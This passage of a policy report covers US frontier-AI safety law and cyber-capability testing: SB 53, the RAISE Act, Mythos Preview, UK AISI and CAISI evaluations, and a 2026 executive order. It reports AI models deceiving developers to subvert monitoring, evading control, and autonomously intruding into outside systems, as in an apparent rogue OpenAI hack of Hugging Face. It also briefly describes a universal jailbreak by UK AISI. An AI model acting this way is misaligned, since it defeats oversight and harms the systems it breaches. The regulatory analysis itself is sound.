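If a company's framework promised to run ExploitGym on every new model with the safeguards off, and to delay release above a certain score, SB 53 would hold the company to that promise. A violation would be much harder to show if the framework promised only that security staff would consider the model's hacking ability and take suitable precautions.

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. The bill requires a company to describe its approach to using outside evaluators but, unlike the EU's code of practice, does not require it to hire any. It also lacks SB 1047's rule against releasing unreasonably risky models.

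This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. Companies also face some pressure to be specific, because journalists, customers and rivals can read the document, and a company that weakens it has to explain why.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The harm must also come from one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

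- "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The second item covers only a narrow range of cyber misuse. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside the cyberattack wording however much damage it does. The EU code's definition of cyber offence would cover it. An autonomous intrusion fits California's wording better because nobody is supervising it, but it is covered only if the possible harm reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion.

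The definition also determines much of what a company must report. There are four categories of critical safety incident, each with a further condition.

| What happens | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The harm comes from a risk that meets the definition above |
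| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | The behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the developer would not have to report the theft in California until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. A signatory to the EU code would have to report it within five days. State officials said OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face also fell below California's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

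A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. The reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature foresaw accidents inside AI labs.

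The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that misses a report, makes a forbidden false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a single penalty would have little financial effect on the largest developers.

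Because most of the evidence is inside the companies, the law also protects some of their employees. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

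A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. It clearly includes members of a safety team, but may not include an engineer who maintains servers and happens to notice a model outside its test environment. California's general whistleblower statute still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of SB 53, but the special protection for warnings about dangers that break no rule would not apply.

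### Arguments for and against the design

Supporters see disclosure as a way to hold companies to their earlier promises. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability and to build up the information that later policy will need. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of hacking tests supports that argument. ExploitGym did not exist when Newsom signed SB 53, and scores on it have already risen sharply. A pass mark set by statute in 2025 would have been based on easier tests that soon stopped distinguishing between the best models.

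Critics' main objection is that the law doesn't require anyone to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's judgement that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. That score depends on accepting the principles, so it is weaker evidence against the law than the lack of systematic verification.

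Fast-changing technology is a reason for SB 53 not to name specific tests, but it isn't a reason to leave out verification. An inspector could check whether a company had run the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, without the state choosing any of the tests. The 2025 report had recommended verification as well as trust ("trust but verify").

Some of the gaps were political choices. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, and that it lost provisions on safety and liability. Wiener now says that California should have kept his original draft, Pho reports. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal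 would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording comes much closer to describing an autonomous intrusion than anything now in the law, and it has no casualty threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to adopt much of California's text but keep several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on that understanding and signed the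 amendments on March 27, 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Full duties apply above | $500 million annual revenue | $500 million annual revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred |
| Office in charge of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
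| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amendments brought New York's definitions into line with California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains, so the high bar for a critical safety incident now applies in both states. They dropped a provision in New York's original bill that covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An autonomous intrusion would have met that definition far more easily than the current one. The original bill's maximum penalties were also ten times higher.

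New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the 72 hours start only when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. A company that investigates for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could still report on time. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so enforcement falls to the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

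The supervising office may be the more important difference. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, has broad power to write and enforce rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports. New York could therefore add detail to its requirements without new legislation, but it would need staff who understand model testing. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

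New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went further on verification in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires AI laboratories to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction required this at the time.

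### The Carnegie study and enforcement so far

On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* explains why each part of the law matters, how SB 53 deals with it and what trade-offs officials face in carrying it out. The study is a policy analysis meant to guide officials, not an audit of the companies.

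The study finds that legislators face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the problem by producing evidence for later laws. The need for that evidence has grown since 2025, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The study expects such incidents to become more frequent.

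Some of California's early decisions about SB 53 could shape its approach for years. Officials must decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and which incident reports to look at first. Singer and colleagues recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a necessary first step.

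Several contributors to the study have close ties to its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, helped lead the 2025 expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, another writer, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, which came after the contributors had finished their work. They justify some caution about its favourable view of the law's basic design, but less about its recommendation on incidents, which goes beyond what SB 53 now requires.

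No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. It is hard to tell whether this reflects good behaviour, a lack of inspectors or quiet negotiation, because incident reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. New York cannot penalise anyone under the RAISE Act until the act takes effect.

### California's plans for a stricter law

California took two small steps towards verification in 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On September 18, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up this work and to recommend changes to the state's safety laws.

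The recommendations, published on November 18, would abandon much of SB 53's original design. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and keep a verified way to shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

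These changes need legislation. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on December 7, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place outside evaluators in the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the computation threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so developers would probably not have to comply with AB 1 before 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent.

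### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, intended to replace differing state rules with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He argued that companies that need approval should get it from one central source instead of having to go to California, New York and elsewhere.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* describes the order's three main measures. The attorney general must create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws it considers onerous, and it must set conditions under which states can keep receiving money from a federal broadband programme. Other departments may also review their discretionary grants. A state could therefore lose federal money even if it wins in court.

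Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* explains that the order itself does not repeal or override any state law. To block SB 53, the federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or Congress would have to pass a new statute overriding it.

The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026. The task force first went to court when it joined a suit that xAI had brought in April against Colorado's AI Act, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. That act deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems, so the case will have little direct bearing on safety frameworks or incident reports.

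The order has not stopped states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed in July. SB 53 remains in force, though it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and members of Congress have since proposed bills that would do so. The law also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal one is at least about as strict.

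## November 2025 to May 2026: an AI-run spying campaign, a withheld model and government testing by agreement

### The espionage campaign

SB 53 was law but not yet in force when Anthropic announced, on November 13, 2025, that spies had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

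Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People picked the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, so this was misuse rather than an autonomous intrusion. The percentage is hard to interpret because a model that sends thousands of requests does most of the work by volume, but the choice of victim may matter more than any single request. The human decisions could also matter legally, because SB 53's wording on cyberattacks seems to exclude attacks that a person supervises.

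Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as stolen secrets. A day later, the company corrected its account from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account and complained that its full report left out the technical traces companies normally publish after an attack, such as network addresses that others can look for in their own records. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence.

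The missing traces matter because, without them, the public has only Anthropic's word for the link to China and for the 80 to 90% figure. Tentler's doubt about what models can do is less convincing, because five months later a model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

No American law at the time required Anthropic to report the campaign. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic had signed, set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks involving a signatory's model, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for missing it.

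### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

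Anthropic published details only of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of its findings, from which attackers can't work out the details. Once a fix is out, Anthropic can reveal the details, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

Anthropic gave defenders the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners were seven large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to test their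 defences by attacking them. Anthropic asked its partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produces. The company also gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers and would have to fix many of the flaws.

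Anthropic made these decisions itself, as no law required it to withhold the model or gave any government a say in who received it. The company did discuss the model's abilities with US officials, and by May the NSA was testing it, according to Defense One (2026). The arrangement was odd because earlier in the year the Trump administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports.

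The launch list favoured large technology companies, which makes sense if the aim is to fix software that billions of people use. A small hospital or a town council benefits only indirectly, when its suppliers send out a fix and someone installs it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. That month the company released Fable, the version with more safeguards, to the public. It has kept later versions of Mythos for vetted organisations, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized Access level.

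### UK AISI's evaluation

UK AISI independently tested Mythos Preview, first on capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty. At the two hardest levels, each model had five runs at every exercise, with up to 50 million tokens per run. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed an exercise before April 2025.

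The institute then tested models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. An attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

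Each attempt could use 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that limit. UK AISI therefore expects a larger token budget to produce better results. A well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens, so the score understates what they could get from the model.

The test was also easier than a real attack because the model started with access to a network that nobody was defending and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

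Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the control systems of an industrial site. It got stuck on the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model, also called Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). This complicates any system of testing before release, because a result applies to the version the company handed over, and a company that keeps training may have a much better one within weeks.

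UK AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. In May, UK AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

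Later results suggest that rapid progress has continued. The newest comparable result is from this autumn, when GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the institute's harder range. Zero Energy has stronger controls, which partly addresses the objection that the simulated companies were too easy to attack.

### Did withholding the model help?

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests within weeks, and anyone could use it through ChatGPT. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* cited this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic had needed to withhold its model.

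In the same round of testing, UK AISI's researchers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many different requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request they tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was effective. A model's public release does not show that release is safe if experts can break its safeguards in a working day.

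One company cannot keep an ability scarce for long if its competitors release models that have it. Open-weight models are further behind but are improving in a similar way. In July, UK AISI found that the best of them matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, but warned that they might not make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The restriction is easier to defend as a head start for people fixing software. Several of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for weeks before the announcement, and 10,000 serious flaws is a lot to find in two months. However, Anthropic's figure is for flaws found, not flaws fixed, and a flaw is still dangerous until it is fixed.

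The model may also deserve less credit than the figure suggests. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed about 270 bugs in Firefox with help from Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla stressed that much depended on the software it had built to direct the models and filter their results, and it had already found many complex flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers can also build such software around whichever model they can get.

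### The testing agreements of May 2026

Mythos made the US government more interested in seeing models early. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 to match the Trump administration's AI policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

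The companies give CAISI access to models before public release, and CAISI can continue testing afterward. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The EU's code of practice is stronger because it requires signatories to provide access to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

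Experts from other parts of the government may take part in the tests, and some tests can be run on classified systems. This matters for hacking because the most realistic test of an attack may depend on secret knowledge of how foreign spies work or where American networks are weak.

The announcement mentions no minimum period for testing and no power to delay a release. CAISI can tell a company about a problem and hope that it acts. This worked at least once, in 2025, when CAISI and UK AISI found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and both companies made improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). But NIST referred readers to the companies' own blogs for the details.

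NIST also said that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST had just mentioned testing before release, testing after release and other research, so "such" could cover all of these. It did not name the models or give the results. One model may account for several evaluations, and some evaluations may have had nothing to do with hacking. Because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had only just signed, most of the tests done under agreements probably involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

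Within days, the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and by May 11 its link led to an error page, according to Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. CAISI's staff were ordered to take the page down but not told why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. Removing the page did not by itself cancel any agreement, but it shows how little political protection CAISI had.

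A dispute over who should test models was behind it. The national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, wanted a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, while Commerce officials wanted to keep the work at CAISI. Uren argues that spies should take part because they know the most about hacking, but shouldn't control the process. Models also raise questions about chemical and biological weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. An agency that breaks into foreign networks also has a use for the flaws that a model finds, so it may be slower than a civilian body to tell the companies that could fix them.

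### What CAISI publishes

In 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models. The reports on individual models that NIST has listed since 2025 cover only Chinese models: several versions of DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3, which CAISI tested with UK AISI.

As a result, the American public can read its government's assessment of Chinese models that anyone can download, but not of the more capable American models that companies share privately. Part of the reason is that a company is more willing to share an unreleased model if its weaknesses will not appear on a government website. But UK AISI also depends on companies' cooperation, and it published hacking results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon after their launch.

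DeepSeek's V4 Pro model performed about as well as the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, but it lagged behind them on CAISI's benchmarks. NIST notes that CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The public has had no similar check from CAISI on an American company's claims since 2024.

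In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the government carried out President Trump's executive order of June 2, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses in public reports about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

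CAISI published reports on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 later in the summer, so the halt was either short or partial. The halt does not seem to have changed much for American models, since CAISI was not publishing reports on those anyway.

NIST has since renamed CAISI to CAISSI. The center's current task is to make voluntary agreements and lead "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Unclassified results are easier to publish, so the government now has one less reason to keep them private.

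### Can the president require testing?

On the day CAISI announced its new agreements, *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, published *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). The New York Times had reported that the administration was considering a review system that would give officials "first access" to new models. *Kicking the Tires* argues that the president probably has no power to make developers take part in such a system unless Congress acts. Dean Ball had himself helped write the administration's AI Action Plan.

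Most of their argument concerns the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose his 2023 reporting duty. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III allows loans, grants and other incentives for producing critical goods. Title VII gives various supporting powers, including powers to demand information from companies and inspect their records and property. Ball and Frazier think that Congress meant these powers for tasks such as finding weak points in military supply chains, and that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't fit neatly under any of the powers.

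How convincing this is depends on what the government demands. If officials want only the results of tests a company has already run, Title VII is a reasonable basis. Biden's order used it this way, but Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it.

Making a company hand over the model is harder to justify. The government could argue that a model is property and that testing it is a form of inspection, or it could try to order access as a priority contract under Title I. Either approach would stretch the act beyond its usual purpose, and the Supreme Court has been unwilling in recent years to find large new regulatory powers in old, general wording.

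A rule requiring companies to wait for approval before releasing a model has the weakest basis of all, because neither the power to inspect something nor the power to buy it first includes the power to keep it off the market.

The argument against using the act is weaker where Ball and Frazier suggest that testing AI models has little direct connection to a specific defence effort. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and officials see attacks on infrastructure as one of the main dangers of models like Mythos. The government could probably show that its purpose was legitimate, but it would have more trouble showing that Congress had authorised it to use the act for testing.

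Two other laws come up in this debate. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The Communications Act of 1934 includes wartime powers over communications facilities. Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss arguments based on either law, which they think courts would probably reject. That seems right for an American company releasing a model to American customers. It may not apply to access from abroad, and in June the government used separate export-control powers against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

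The president has more control over what the government buys. According to NIST, CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to evaluate AI systems at the buying stage. The White House could refuse to buy any model that had not been tested. This would pressure companies that want government contracts, but a company could still release a model to everyone else before it was tested.

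Congress could settle the question with a statute. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) argues that Congress should define a narrow group of models, list the risks to test for, set time limits, protect trade secrets, and provide for public reporting and a right of appeal. He warns that without such limits, a safety review could turn into a licensing system. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, worries that any review would slow innovation to the pace of the federal government. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, would accept a review that took a few days or weeks.

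### The voluntary route and its weak point

Ball and Frazier's alternative needs no new law. A developer would give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell CISA, the agency that helps civilian bodies defend their networks. CISA's director would decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely soon. If so, the agency could use an existing emergency fund to help states, cities and private companies find and fix their weaknesses before the model came out.

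Ball and Frazier think companies would agree to the test because if a company skipped it and attacks followed, the public would blame the company. They imagine a powerful model coming out days before an election, with the losing side claiming that hackers had used it to change the result. A company that had given officials time to prepare would be in a much better position to answer that claim.

This reasoning works best for large companies with reputations to protect and governments to sell to. A developer that is behind its competitors and sees a quick release as its best chance of catching up has less reason to cooperate. The May agreements suggest that this is not a serious problem yet, since five of the leading American developers had signed.

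The legal condition for spending the money may be harder to meet. The law defines a significant incident broadly, as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, and Ball and Frazier believe the wide release of a dangerous model would qualify. But the incident must also be "specific" and imminent. Before a release, nobody knows who will attack whom, so a cautious official could reasonably conclude there was no specific incident to declare.

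CISA's weakened state was a more immediate problem. The administration had made broad cuts to the agency's staff, and CISA played a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom at CISA to share information with. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that such cuts and the administration's contradictory positions on regulation make it hard to trust the government to oversee AI risks at all.

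A few weeks of warning help only if someone uses them to repair systems. In the spring of 2026, the government was getting better at finding out what new models could do, but the agency that was supposed to act on the warnings was losing staff.

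## June to August 2026: a voluntary US framework and an export ban

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of new models' hacking abilities. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. By August, officials had finished the rules for the review, but they decided not to publish them.

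### The order of June 2

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until August 1 to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

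The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. This strengthened the intelligence agencies' position in the spring's dispute over who should test models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the reviews, because it had the technical staff and existing testing agreements with the main developers.

A threshold based on measured ability avoids a weakness of the European and Californian laws, which count the computation used in training. Keeping the tests classified prevents developers from training a model to pass them, and lets the government use software flaws that it doesn't want to reveal. But a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

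The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else gets it.

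The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and insider risk. These matter to a developer because it is handing over an unreleased product that may be worth billions of dollars, and a leak from a government office would do as much damage as one from the developer's own offices.

Like other capability evaluations, the benchmark measures the risk of misuse better than the risk of autonomous intrusion. The order also does not require developers of covered models to contain them during tests or to report accidents.

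### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws so that teams did not unknowingly scan the same system. It would also check that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the fixes. This could address a problem with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose partners had found flaws faster than maintainers could be expected to fix them.

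The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. Its information-sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and disclosures when they share details of threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. A senior official acknowledged that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in the group's lawsuit to obtain the framework's text.

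The order also directed agencies to strengthen their own defences and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It directed prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI.

### The bar on licensing, and the cut from 90 days to 30

Nothing in Section 3 of the order, which contains the framework, may be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can therefore release its model without joining the review, or join and release it despite officials' concerns. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but both the May draft and the signed order ruled that out, according to Tech Policy Press.

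The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump declined to sign it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and signed the new version less than two weeks later. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shorter period the only substantive change. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that the signed order also brought the commerce secretary into the consultations, and that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

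The worry about competitiveness was reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on British tests within weeks, so a company that waited three months could have lost its lead to one that didn't. Thirty days is also close to the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for evaluation, which is 20 business days, or about four weeks. The shorter limit probably did little harm to testing, though it left less time to repair vulnerable systems before a release. Because the order allows access for "up to" 30 days, a company could offer much less.

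### The letter of June 12

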